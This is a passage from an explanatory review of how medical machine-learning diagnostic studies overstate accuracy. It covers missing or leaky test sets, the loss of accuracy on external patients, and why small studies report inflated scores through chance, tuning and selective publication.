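The reviewers' table of methods lists training and test sets for six of the other 11, and a training set and an "internal validation" set for another. Two used cross-validation, and two tested a model on patients from other hospitals. The table therefore does not support the conclusion that these 11 tested their models on the training data. Yan and colleagues do not explain why the six test sets did not count as independent.

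The most detailed recent appraisal covers antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes survive the drugs meant to kill them. Models in this field predict, for example, which drugs will work against an infection, using the microbe's genome or the patient's records. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, found 725 eligible studies and read 80 of them in full:

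| Best evaluation in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| External validation | 36 (45%) |
| Internal validation only | 43 (54%) |
| Apparent performance only | 1 (1%) |

The reviewers chose these 80 studies with a score that gave the most weight to signs of external validation and also favoured often-cited papers and tests in real use, so the sample is not typical of the field. Studies that report only apparent performance would have been less likely to be selected, and their share among all 725 could well be higher than 1 in 80.

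Even in this favourable sample, seven studies described a random split of a single dataset as "external" validation or called the test part "independent". One split its data into 744 training cases and 319 test cases "to ensure robust external validation". Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues found that 60 of the 80 studies addressed overfitting, but judged that 34 of those did so only partly.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

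Reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault, so averaging these results would not give the share of diagnostic studies without a test set. Park and colleagues accept careful cross-validation in place of a separate test set. A review of COVID-19 models, cited by Andaur Navarro and colleagues, rated all 57 of its machine-learning studies at high risk of bias, partly because they relied on a split between training and test data. PROBAST guidance recommends other methods over a random split, especially in small studies. A study that relied on a split could therefore pass one review and fail another.

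Reviewers can also disagree when they apply the same definition to the same papers. In the antimicrobial-resistance appraisal, one person first judged that 11 of the 80 studies had misdescribed their validation. A language model then read the papers under the same rules and counted nine. After the reviewers settled each disagreement, the count was eight, consisting of the seven random splits and one study with a similar claim.

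Unclear papers make the estimates more uncertain. In the random sample, 17 models came with too little information to judge. If all of them had handled overfitting badly, the share would rise from 39% to 50%. In the Alzheimer's review, counting the 11 unclear studies as faulty would raise the share from 14% to 39%. A review that doesn't count such studies as faulty will find less of the problem in a field with poor reporting, even if the research is no better.

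A clear description doesn't rule out leakage either. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code behind studies that predicted civil wars and found leaks in four papers. According to Princeton University, no one could have found these errors by reading the papers. Nearly all the medical reviews rely on reading papers, so they can miss such errors. The 85 neuroimaging studies at low risk have no visible leak, but some may have a hidden one.

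Overall bias ratings are even less suitable for counting missing test sets. PROBAST covers four areas (participants, predictors, outcome and analysis), and a serious problem in any one is enough for a high-risk rating. Andaur Navarro and colleagues gave this rating to 133 of their 152 models, including 56 of the 58 diagnostic ones. But 76 of the 152 had dealt with overfitting properly. Even if all the other 76 were at high risk, at least 57 models must have received the rating for some other reason. Common problems were too few patients with the outcome (85 models) and poor handling of missing data (62 models).

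The results were more extreme in the surgical bleeding review, where Yan and colleagues rated all 23 studies at high risk. Each study's choice of patients was enough for that rating, because the researchers used existing records instead of recruiting patients for the study.

Reviewers also differ in how strictly they judge risk of bias. Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues rated the evaluation of the model at high risk in 9 of their 80 studies and as unclear in 55. They cite an earlier review of drug-resistant infections in intensive care, which used the original PROBAST and rated 87% at high risk. The two reviews covered different studies, and the newer one favoured better studies, but part of the difference may come from how readily each team chose "unclear" over "high".

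### Has a complete lack of test data become rarer?

The figures are consistent with a decline in the problem. In the 2008 journals, most studies that developed a model reported results only for the patients used to build it, compared with 1 of the 80 studies appraised in 2026. But the earlier studies were mostly about prognosis, and the later ones came from a single field and a sample chosen partly for good validation. The survey of 65 medical papers listed for 2023, in which 42% lacked a split, does not fit a steady decline.

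A recent review can also include old studies. The 41 studies of children's lung sounds date from the 1990s to 2024, so the 11 with a high-risk test do not describe current practice.

A better comparison would have the same reviewers apply the same definition to studies from different years. The Alzheimer's review did this and found that the share of studies at high risk of leakage fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but there is no sign of a decline apart from the first three studies. The 67% is 2 of 3 studies and the 9.5% is 2 of 21, which leaves 2 of 20 (10%) at high risk in the remaining years.

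Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues looked for a trend in external validation. Among the 70 appraised studies from complete calendar years, the odds that a study had external validation rose by an estimated 8% a year. The confidence interval runs from an 11% fall to a 34% rise, so the data do not show whether practice improved. How the reviewers selected these studies could also have distorted the trend.

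The wording of abstracts changed much more clearly. Across all 725 eligible studies, the share of abstracts that mentioned external validation rose from 8.3% in 2016 to 2025 to 23.6% in the first eight months of 2026. The reviewers think the most likely explanation is the arrival of TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, since authors can adopt a guideline's vocabulary faster than they can change how they design studies. Surveys that search abstracts for such terms could therefore suggest that study design has improved when it has not.

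There is better evidence that subtler faults persist. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 still describe studies in which the same patients may appear in both the training and test sets, and studies that call a random split external validation. Older reviews, such as the one by Bouwmeester and colleagues, did not count most of these faults, so there is no baseline for judging whether they have become more or less common.

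These counts don't measure how often teams choose a model by its test score and then report that score. Reviewers can't detect this in a paper that describes only the chosen model, even if the data are properly split, with no patient in both the training and test sets.

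## How much accuracy disappears when models are tested on new patients?

Testing a model later on patients from elsewhere can expose inflation that readers cannot detect in the original paper, because those patients had no influence on the team's choices. Models usually score lower in these tests. Part of the drop occurs because the original score was too optimistic, and this part would appear even with new patients from the same hospital. The rest comes from real differences between the groups, such as patients' ages, disease severity or the scanner used.

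### Telling optimism from population differences

Imagine two teams that each report an AUC of 0.92 on their tuning data. Each model then has an AUC of 0.78 at a second hospital. Both teams had also set aside local patients and left them untouched until the end:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported AUC, on tuning data | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUC on the untouched local test set | 0.80 | 0.90 |
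| AUC at the second hospital | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fall from optimism | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Fall from population differences | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Team A's model was never as good as 0.92, even at its own hospital, and probably needs training data from more patients or a simpler design. Team B's model works almost as well as reported where the team built it, but needs training data from more places. Without the local test sets, both studies would show the same fall from 0.92 to 0.78, and readers couldn't tell which problem each team had.

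Larger test sets make the estimated drop in accuracy more precise. With 50 diseased and 150 healthy patients in each test set, the margin of error on the 0.12 difference between Team B's two test scores is about 0.10. With ten times as many patients, it would be about 0.03.

The two causes can also offset each other. If the second hospital had easier cases, Team A's model might score 0.92 there too, and the original figure would seem correct even though it was too high.

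*Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* reports all three scores for a real neural network, which looks for lesions in capsule endoscopy images. Its AUC was 0.998 on the internal validation images, which probably served for tuning, 0.998 on 80,000 local test images and 0.922 on 256,591 outside images. Specificity fell from 98.7% in the local test to 76.0% outside. By the arithmetic above, the whole fall comes from population differences, provided the team kept each patient's images on one side of the local split. Otherwise the local score was inflated too, and some of the fall comes from optimism.

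Tests at several outside hospitals also help show why accuracy falls, because any inflation in the reported score adds the same amount to the drop at every hospital. In *Discrimination of ground‐glass nodular lung adenocarcinoma pathological subtypes via transfer learning*, a model that distinguishes subtypes of lung cancer had an AUC of 0.97 on its training patients and 0.92 on internal validation patients. It scored lower on the external sets, but it did significantly better on one of them than on another, and inflation in the reported score cannot explain that difference.

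The mix of cases alone can change a model's score. Suppose a model detects 90% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones at every hospital. Its sensitivity is 84% where 80% of the diseased patients have advanced disease, but 69% where only 30% do.

Researchers quoted by Radiology Business compared deep learning with health-care professionals and found that internal validation overestimated the accuracy of both. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the professionals' lower scores on outside cases, because doctors are not fitted to a study's data. A more plausible explanation is that the outside cases were harder, though different doctors may also have read them.

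Even a held-out local test set may not reveal a fault that affects every sample in the study. If a laboratory processes all its tumour samples in one week and all its normal samples in the next, a model can learn to recognise the processing week instead of the tumour. The local test samples were processed on the same schedule, so the model's score drops only when it is tested on samples from another laboratory, and the drop then looks like the result of a difference between patient populations.

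*Cautionary note on using cross-validation for molecular classification* (Qin, Huang and Begg, 2016) used two sets of measurements of the same tumour samples, one with uniform handling and one without, to estimate the effects of biology and of handling. The researchers then simulated studies that combined these effects in various ways. When handling differed systematically between the groups, cross-validation gave error rates that were too low. Normalisation, a standard adjustment meant to remove handling effects, sometimes made the bias worse. Cross-validation was unbiased when the researchers balanced handling across the groups.

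### Gene and protein classifiers

Castaldi, Dahabreh and Ioannidis (2011), in *An empirical assessment of validation practices for molecular classifiers*, collected 35 studies that had tested a classifier based on molecular data, such as gene or protein measurements, on independent patients. For 28 of them, they could compare this test with the study's own cross-validation:

| Median | Cross-validation | Independent validation |
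|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% | 88% |
| Specificity | 98% | 81% |

Going by the medians, the share of disease-free patients whom a classifier wrongly flagged rose from 2% to 19%.

Castaldi and colleagues also combined sensitivity and specificity in the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in diseased patients divided by the odds in healthy ones. This ratio was 3.26 times as high in cross-validation as in independent validation (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 5.21), roughly the difference between a classifier with 88% sensitivity and specificity and one with 80% for both. The medians in the table imply a much larger difference, a factor of about 25. The two summaries can differ this much because odds grow very fast as a score approaches 100%, and because the medians may come from different studies. The specificity figures therefore probably overstate the fall in a typical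 study.

These results come closer than most to showing how much accuracy is inflated when studies lack a proper test, because most of the studies had cross-validated in ways that Castaldi and colleagues considered likely to overestimate accuracy. But the drops in accuracy also reflect differences between patient groups and laboratories, and the comparison has no clean held-out test on patients from the original source to separate these effects from the inflation.

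Few studies in this collection could reliably detect a drop in their own classifier's accuracy. If sensitivity had fallen by 20% between cross-validation and independent validation, the median study would have had a 36% chance of detecting it. For specificity, the chance was 29%. A study that found no significant drop is therefore weak evidence that its cross-validation estimate was right.

Some classifiers lose little accuracy on new patients. In *Robust meta-analysis of gene expression using the elastic net*, a classifier for four types of lung cancer correctly classified 91.3% of samples in three independent data sets, nearly the same as in cross-validation. The researchers had trained it on several studies and cross-validated by leaving out one whole study at a time, so the cross-validation estimate already allowed for differences between laboratories. They also merged each new data set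 with the training data before fitting the classifier, which may have made the new samples easier to classify.

### Deep learning in radiology

For medical images, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared internal and external scores for 86 algorithms from 83 studies. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a trade-press report on the review, gives the full breakdown as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

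| Change in AUC on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

AUC fell by at least 0.05 on new patients for 42 algorithms and rose by as much for only 4. Chance alone would produce about as many large rises as large falls. The comparison is slightly unfair because an AUC of 0.97 cannot rise by 0.05, but most of the large falls must still have a cause other than chance.

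Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger fall in accuracy and found none, so they could not say what caused it. If optimism were the main cause, algorithms developed on more patients should have lost less accuracy. The lack of such a pattern points towards population differences, but not strongly, because the external data sets were smaller than the development sets and the extra chance variation could have hidden a real pattern.

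The few large rises do not show that those models work especially well elsewhere. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports a warning from Yu and colleagues that an external score can be "misleadingly high". The external images may be unusually clear examples or contain text or markers that give away the diagnosis. The algorithm with the largest rise was tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound scans that contained very straightforward cases.

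Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, including many on outlining organs or tumours rather than diagnosing disease. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on external data. Results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%, and 60 of the 77 reported a loss of no more than 10%. The review covers much of the same period and field as Yu's, so the two may share many studies and should not count as independent confirmation.

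Neither average measures the effect of having no test set. The comparisons included only studies with both an internal and an external score, and the internal score could come from a careful local test or from images the team had also used to tune the model. A fall of 0.10 could therefore be due entirely to differences between patient populations in one study and entirely to an inflated internal score in another.

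### Reviews of single diseases

Smaller reviews found similar results. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo, 2026) examined 47 recent studies on type 2 diabetes and its complications. Eight reported comparable internal and external AUCs for the same model. The external AUC was lower in six and higher in two, with a median change of about −0.03. The largest falls were from 0.851 to 0.785, from 0.96 to 0.90 and from 0.89 to 0.83.

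Eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least six of the eight would fall about 14% of the time. One of the three largest falls, from an internal AUC of 0.96 to an external AUC of 0.90, could also be due to chance, because the external result's 95% confidence interval (0.82 to 0.97) includes 0.96.

Orozco-Romero and colleagues describe internal estimates as "optimistic by construction". This is too sweeping for an untouched local test set, but it applies to studies that present a training score as their main result, and the review found several. In one, the AUC fell from 0.725 on the training data to 0.698 in validation, and in another it fell from 0.705 to 0.666. These gaps are about as large as the median fall between internal and external tests. For a heart failure model, the review compares a training AUC of 0.892 with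 an external one of 0.80, so the fall of 0.09 includes both overfitting and any difference between the populations.

A Chinese team led by Shi used data from 200 patients to build a model that predicts blood loss of at least 2,500 ml during spinal surgery. According to Yan and colleagues, its AUC was 0.85 in internal validation and 0.80 on 76 patients in a separate cohort. When a second team, led by de Reus, tested the model on 880 patients in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, its AUC fell to 0.63.

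The drop from 0.85 to 0.80 may be due entirely to chance. The published confidence interval for the 0.80 is 0.77 to 0.86, but a test on 76 patients should have a margin of error of at least 0.10 in each direction. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop to 0.63, which was measured on 880 patients and has an interval of 0.58 to 0.68.

How much of that second drop comes from an inflated 0.80 depends on how Shi's team used its 76 patients. If the team looked at them only after choosing the model, the 0.80 is not systematically too high, and the drop mostly reflects differences between countries in patients, surgery or records. If it compared its six algorithms on those patients and kept the best, they were tuning data, and the 0.80 was already too high.

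Yan and colleagues conclude that performance generally declined in external validation, and use this model as their main example. But their table gives both scores for four other models, and only two of those fell, from 0.88 to 0.82 and from 0.87 to 0.81, while the other two rose, from 0.82 to 0.85 and from 0.69 to 0.70. This model's drop to 0.63 is the worst result in the review and is not typical.

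In Parkinson's disease, the drop in accuracy seems to depend on the type of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, lists a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 when researchers tested it on groups of speakers left out of training. Another model, based on handwriting and movement, had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 82%. This fell to between 38% and 65% on languages absent from its training data, compared with 50% for guessing. A change of language is a clear population difference, so these drops provide little evidence about whether the original tests were sound.

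Several models based on brain scans or EEG recordings kept nearly all their accuracy on outside data, and one EEG model rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. A near-perfect external score needs as much checking as an internal one. If a team retrains its model from scratch on the outside recordings and splits them by segment instead of by person, data from the same person can end up in both the training and test sets, repeating the leak from the internal test.

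*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes a model by Zabor and colleagues for melanoma of the eye. Its internal AUC was 0.849 after a bootstrap correction for optimism, and its AUC on 240 patients from another hospital was 0.861. This is what one would expect if the correction had removed the optimism and the two groups of patients were similar. One model cannot prove that the correction worked, because an easier group of patients could have hidden some remaining optimism.

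### Which models get a second test

All these comparisons leave out models that nobody tested again. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021) found external validations for only 556 (40%) of the 1,382 cardiovascular disease models in a registry. At least half of those 556 had been validated just once, while one model had 86 validations. Castaldi and colleagues searched 758 papers that cited the studies in their sample and found only one further independent validation of any of the classifiers.

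This selection could bias the average fall in either direction. Researchers may prefer to retest models with impressive scores, which are more likely than other scores to be partly due to luck, so the average fall would be larger than for a typical model. But a team whose model fails at a second hospital may omit that result or never publish the study, which would make the average fall too small. Kelly and colleagues suspected such publication bias because scores were so high in both internal and external tests.

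The typical losses in these reviews probably underestimate the drop for models that were never evaluated on separate test data. Most of the comparisons start from an internal validation score, so they leave out the drop from apparent performance (the score on the training data) to that validation score. A model with only an apparent score would be subject to this drop as well as any fall between hospitals.

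### Comparing better and worse studies

Some reviewers compare studies that used stronger and weaker methods instead of following one model to a new hospital. This works poorly when the studies have little else in common. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, pooled sensitivity was 92% and specificity was 94% in 20 studies with only internal validation, compared with 90% and 92% in nine studies with external validation. The difference is small, but the two groups contain different models, and the results of the nine studies vary so much that the predicted sensitivity in another such study ranges from 32% to 99%.

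A better design compares two methods on the same patients. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, looked at 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that developed both a logistic regression and a machine-learning model from clinical data. Machine-learning models are more flexible and overfit more, so a faulty test should inflate their reported accuracy more than that of logistic regression. If machine learning is better, its advantage should remain when the test is fair.

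The reviewers found 282 comparisons of AUCs in 58 of the papers. They rated a comparison at low risk of bias only if the validation was sound and the team had treated both methods alike, for example by giving them the same predictors. They measured the difference on the logit scale, log(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which stretches out values close to 1:

| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Advantage of machine learning, in logit(AUC) | If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, machine learning has |
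|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

On average, an apparent gain of 0.06 in AUC disappeared in the fairer comparisons. Faulty validation is a plausible reason, as it was the most common problem. Validation was unclear or possibly biased in 48 of the 71 studies, often because the team had tuned the model or selected variables on all the data. Seven studies had no validation.

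The result does not isolate the effect of a missing test set, however, because a comparison also counted as high-risk if the paper was unclear or if the team had corrected for a rare outcome in only one of the two models. The comparisons at low and high risk also came from different data sets, and machine learning may have had more to gain in some of them. A simple account based on overfitting does not explain why the median difference between the methods was close to zero (−0.005 in AUC) in the 23 comparisons from studies with more than 100 predictors, all of which were at high risk of bias. Most of the 71 studies concerned prognosis, and the review excluded models that read individual images.

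Venema and colleagues combined both approaches. They tracked how the same models performed on new patients and compared models developed with better and worse methods. They rated each of the 556 retested models using six questions from PROBAST, including whether the developers had enough events per variable and whether they had corrected for optimism. They rated a model high-risk if it had even one bad answer, and 527 models did.

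They expressed each fall as a share of the model's original advantage over guessing:

change = (AUC on new patients − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5).

A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is therefore a 50% loss. Both AUCs were available for 1,147 validations, and Venema and colleagues also judged whether the new patients closely resembled the original ones in features such as diagnosis, treatment and length of follow-up:

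| New patients | High-risk models, median change (validations) | Low-risk models, median change (validations) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −11.7% (1,113) | −0.9% (28) |
| Closely related | −8.8% (599) | −1.4% (20) |
| Distantly related | −17.4% (423) | +4.2% (6) |

An original AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.765 at high risk of bias and 0.797 at low risk, based on the medians in the top row.

The row for closely related patients comes closest to isolating optimism, because it removes many of the population differences. High-risk models still lost 8.8% there, or about 0.03 for an original AUC of 0.80. They lost about twice as much among distantly related patients, which suggests that weak methods and population differences both matter. The two effects cannot simply be added, because the rows contain different models and even closely related groups can differ in how severe their cases are. Venema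 and colleagues note that a statistical method can estimate the effect of case mix, but it requires each patient's data, which they did not have.

Results also varied widely around the medians. In a quarter of validations of high-risk models, the loss was at least 33%, equivalent to the AUC falling from 0.80 to 0.70 or lower. In another quarter, the AUC rose by 2.6% or more on the same relative scale. A high-risk rating is therefore a poor predictor of how much any single model's accuracy will change. The ratings are also uncertain, as *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* found low agreement between people applying PROBAST to the same studies.

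The contrast with low-risk models rests on only 28 validations, and it does not isolate the effect of lacking a test set, because models can be rated high-risk for other reasons. A low-risk rating does not prove that the testing was sound either. Venema and colleagues did not penalise a model for lacking a correction for optimism if it had at least 25 events per candidate variable, because they expected negligible overfitting in samples that large. Some low-risk models may therefore have kept their accuracy because they were developed on many patients, not because they were tested well.

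## Why do small studies tend to report higher accuracy?

In several fields of diagnostic research, studies with more patients report lower accuracy than studies with fewer. This is unexpected because chance patterns have less influence on a model trained on more patients, so it should be at least as accurate on new ones.

### Alzheimer's disease, speech and psychiatry

In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) combined 478 studies from six systematic reviews of models that detect or predict Alzheimer's disease, mostly from brain scans. Sample sizes had grown over the years, with the largest exceeding a thousand people, but studies with larger samples tended to report lower accuracy. This was particularly true of studies predicting whether a patient with mild memory problems will develop the disease, which is the most useful question for doctors. Later studies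 with large samples did better than earlier ones of similar size, so methods did improve over time.

Studies of models that detect dementia from speech show the same pattern. In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022) fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of sample size for 59 classifiers from three reviews covering 77 studies. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm. If they used the natural logarithm, as seems likely, that is about 9 points for every tenfold increase in sample size. For classifiers that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, the line would then give an accuracy of about 88% in a study of 30 people and 79% in a study of 300.

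Reported accuracy may fall somewhat less steeply with sample size than Berisha and colleagues found. When a paper described several models, they used the one with the highest accuracy, and the best of several scores is more inflated in a small sample.

*Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports a correlation of −0.41 between sample size and accuracy across brain-scan studies of established schizophrenia, meaning that smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. For first episodes of psychosis, the correlation was −0.59 after the researchers dropped one outlying study. In the schizophrenia studies, sample size accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

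The contrast between small and large studies is sharpest for depression. In a 2018 competition, 49 teams used brain scans from 2,240 participants to try to distinguish people with depression from healthy people. The organisers withheld the test set until the end, and the teams' accuracy on it ranged from 60% to 65%. Many earlier studies with far fewer participants had reported 80% or more.

### Thousands of small studies from one large one

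In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (2021), Flint, Cearns and colleagues used the competition's data to find out what accuracy small studies of the same people would have reported. They kept 934 people with depression and 934 without. A support vector machine trained and tested on these 1,868 people was right 61% of the time.

They then imitated small studies by drawing random samples of 4 to 150 people, 1,000 samples at each size, and running leave-one-out cross-validation on each. In two further experiments they varied only the training set or only the test set. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy at two sizes, with the standard deviation in brackets:

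| What varied in size | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 10% to 95% (15 points) | 35% to 81% (6 points) |
| The training set, with 300 test patients | 32% to 69% (7 points) | 51% to 70% (3 points) |
| The test set, with one model trained on 1,254 people | 35% to 95% (10 points) | 51% to 79% (4 points) |

(The abstract gives 75% as the highest accuracy for studies of 100 people, but the results section gives 81%.)

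Small test sets produced the very high scores. Small training sets made some models worse, and no model trained on 20 people scored above 69% on a large test set. The last row slightly understates the spread, because test sets of 100 drawn from the same 300 people overlap, which makes their scores more alike.

The spread in accuracy occurs even when a classifier ignores the brain scans. Flint and colleagues tested a dummy classifier that only guessed, and it averaged 50% accuracy but reached 85% on one test set of 20 people. Another 48 combinations of model and pre-processing gave results similar to the main model's.

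Small samples did not raise average accuracy, which was 56% in studies of 20 people and 60% in studies of 100, according to tables in the 2019 preprint of the same paper. Scores that were far too low were about as common as scores that were far too high. If researchers had published all of these small studies, their average would have been close to the right answer. Small studies can therefore look better than large ones only if something removes the low scores or pushes scores up.

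### How selection turns scatter into high accuracy

Suppose many teams each develop a model that is right for 70% of new patients, and each tests its model properly on 30 patients. The standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or 8.4 percentage points. About 16% of the teams will get at least 24 of the 30 patients right, which is 80%. If only those teams publish, the average published accuracy is 82.5%, although no team made a mistake. (The normal approximation, which ignores that scores move in steps of one patient, gives about 84%.)

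With 300 test patients, the standard error is 2.6 points and fewer than 1 team in 10,000 reaches 80%. A strict rule of this kind would leave almost no large studies in print, so it cannot by itself explain why the large studies that do appear report lower accuracy. A looser rule can. In the last column below, every result of 80% or more appears, along with one in five of the others:

| Test patients | Teams scoring 80% or more | Average if only those publish | Average if one in five of the others also publish |
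|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 81.0% | 70.7% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 80.4% | 70.0% |

Published accuracy now falls by about 5 points between 30 and 300 patients, even though every model is equally good. That is roughly half the fall that Berisha and colleagues found in speech studies over a tenfold increase in study size. Large studies may also be more likely than small ones to publish disappointing results, since a team that has recruited hundreds of patients has more reason to do so. This would steepen the decline.

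*Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (2021), an earlier paper from Berisha's group, describes the published record as the "upper envelope" of such scattered estimates, meaning the highest of them. As samples grow, the estimates scatter less, so the highest ones fall even if the models stay the same or improve.

Accuracy probably varies more across real studies than these calculations allow. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) puts the error in measured accuracy at about 10 percentage points either way for 100 people, a typical sample in brain imaging. It also warns that the variation between folds understates this error, because the folds share most of their training data. *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025) tested models that detect depression from speech, using many combinations of training and test sizes, and found that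 results varied too much when the test set had fewer than about 1,000 data points. Almost all past studies in that field used a few hundred.

### Why scatter alone is not enough

Flint and colleagues suggest that small test sets may explain many of the very high accuracies in the literature, but their own figures make it unlikely that chance and selective publication are the only causes. Only about 1% of their simulated studies of 20 people had an accuracy above 80%, and fewer than 0.5% of those with 40 people did. At that rate, without other causes, each published study of 40 people with an accuracy above 80% would imply about 200 or more unpublished ones, which is hard to believe given how many such results the field has produced.

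The simulated teams, however, ran one model with default settings and kept their training and test data separate. Real teams often tune models, select features and compare models on the same patients they use to measure accuracy. This inflates the reported accuracy, and the inflation is also larger in small samples, as in Roth's experiments.

Optimism and selective publication reinforce each other. In the earlier example, teams had 30 test patients and a true accuracy of 70%. If each team tries three versions of its model on those patients and keeps the best, the share of teams reaching 80% rises from 16% to 41%, assuming the versions make their mistakes independently. Many more teams then have a result worth submitting, and they don't have to discard a whole study to get it. With 300 test patients, almost no team reaches 80% even after three attempts.

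Several teams can also collectively overfit a dataset even if no single team does. Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* that researchers who keep reusing a public test set gradually adapt their methods to it. They also cite an experiment in which 46 teams received the same data and research question but produced widely different models and performance estimates. A reader who saw only the best of the 46 results would be misled, even if every team had worked carefully.

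The real differences between good methods can be small compared with chance variation in their scores. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle, each of which scored entries on one test set during the contest and another at the end. In five of them, the typical change in score between the two test sets was larger than the gap between the winner and an entry at the top 10% mark. In a sixth, scores fell on the second test set by more than that gap, a sign of overfitting to the first.

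### Too many AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

Selective reporting can be detected in published results. Researchers often describe an AUC above 0.7 as acceptable, above 0.8 as excellent and above 0.9 as outstanding, although these thresholds have no scientific basis. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) reasoned that AUCs from thousands of unrelated studies should form a smooth curve, with no jumps at round numbers. They used a program to extract 306,888 AUCs from 96,986 abstracts in PubMed, a large index of medical papers.

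The curve had thousands more AUC values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and thousands fewer just below. Rounding to one decimal place did not cause the peaks, because the researchers had excluded values reported that way, such as "0.8". The pattern remained when they kept only the highest AUC from each abstract.

Journals could cause this excess of AUCs above 0.8 by rejecting papers that report 0.79, and authors could cause it by reanalysing their data until 0.79 became 0.81. To distinguish these explanations, White and colleagues looked at *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact or novelty. Its abstracts had a similar excess, which suggests that authors were responsible. The evidence isn't decisive, because authors may have prepared a paper for a more selective journal before sending it to *PLOS ONE*.

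White and colleagues covered all kinds of AUC, including those of single blood tests and simple risk scores, and did not compare small studies with large ones. Their study therefore shows that researchers select or adjust results near the thresholds, but not how much this adds to the accuracy that small diagnostic studies report. Moving an AUC from 0.79 to 0.81 is also a small change, and the histogram cannot show larger inflation that carries a model well past a threshold.

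Selective emphasis also appears in the wording of recent medical AI papers. *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, by Yuan and Tan, examined 423 studies published in 2023. In 56% of them, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on statistically significant results, and 24% recommended clinical use without external validation in the same study. Both classifications depend partly on judgement, and a second reviewer checked only the uncertain cases.

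Psychology has more direct evidence of how selection can affect published results. Some psychology journals accept "registered reports", which are studies they commit to publishing before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 standard papers had positive results, against 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

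### Evidence from neurosurgery

The largest recent collection of studies gives mixed support. Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, reviewed 1,063 studies. Of the 451 that reported an AUC, only 35 had one below 0.70. A funnel plot sets each study's result against its standard error, and imprecise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Theirs was strongly lopsided, as it would be if researchers rarely published low results.

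Part of the lopsidedness may arise because Ghimire and colleagues plotted the AUC on the logit scale, where values close to 1 have larger standard errors. The same happens with accuracy. With 100 patients, the standard error on that scale is 0.22 for an accuracy of 70% and 0.46 for 95%. High scores therefore look less precise even when every study is the same size.

Sample size explained only 3.6% of the variance between the neurosurgical studies. The average AUC was 0.86 both overall and in the 241 studies that validated their models on later or outside patients, so weak validation alone does not account for the high average. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty, with average AUCs ranging from 0.73 for predicting whether epilepsy surgery will stop seizures to 0.91 for detecting a particular tumour mutation from scans. These differences can easily hide an effect of sample size.

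### More uniform patients and other explanations

Small studies might also report higher accuracy because their task is easier. A team that recruits 40 people at one hospital may get patients of similar age with clear-cut symptoms, all scanned on the same machine. A study of 2,000 people usually needs several hospitals and includes milder and more complicated cases. The small study's figure could then be correct for patients like its own, and accuracy would fall in larger studies because the patients are different. Small studies can also spend more on measuring each person, which may provide more information.

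Flint and colleagues argue that uniform patients cannot explain their results, since they drew their samples at random and the dummy classifier ignored the patients altogether. They are right about their experiment, which shows that chance can produce 95% accuracy without uniform patients. But a random 20 people are on average as varied as the full group, so the experiment cannot rule out that uniform patients contribute to high accuracy in published studies, where real teams recruit the patients.

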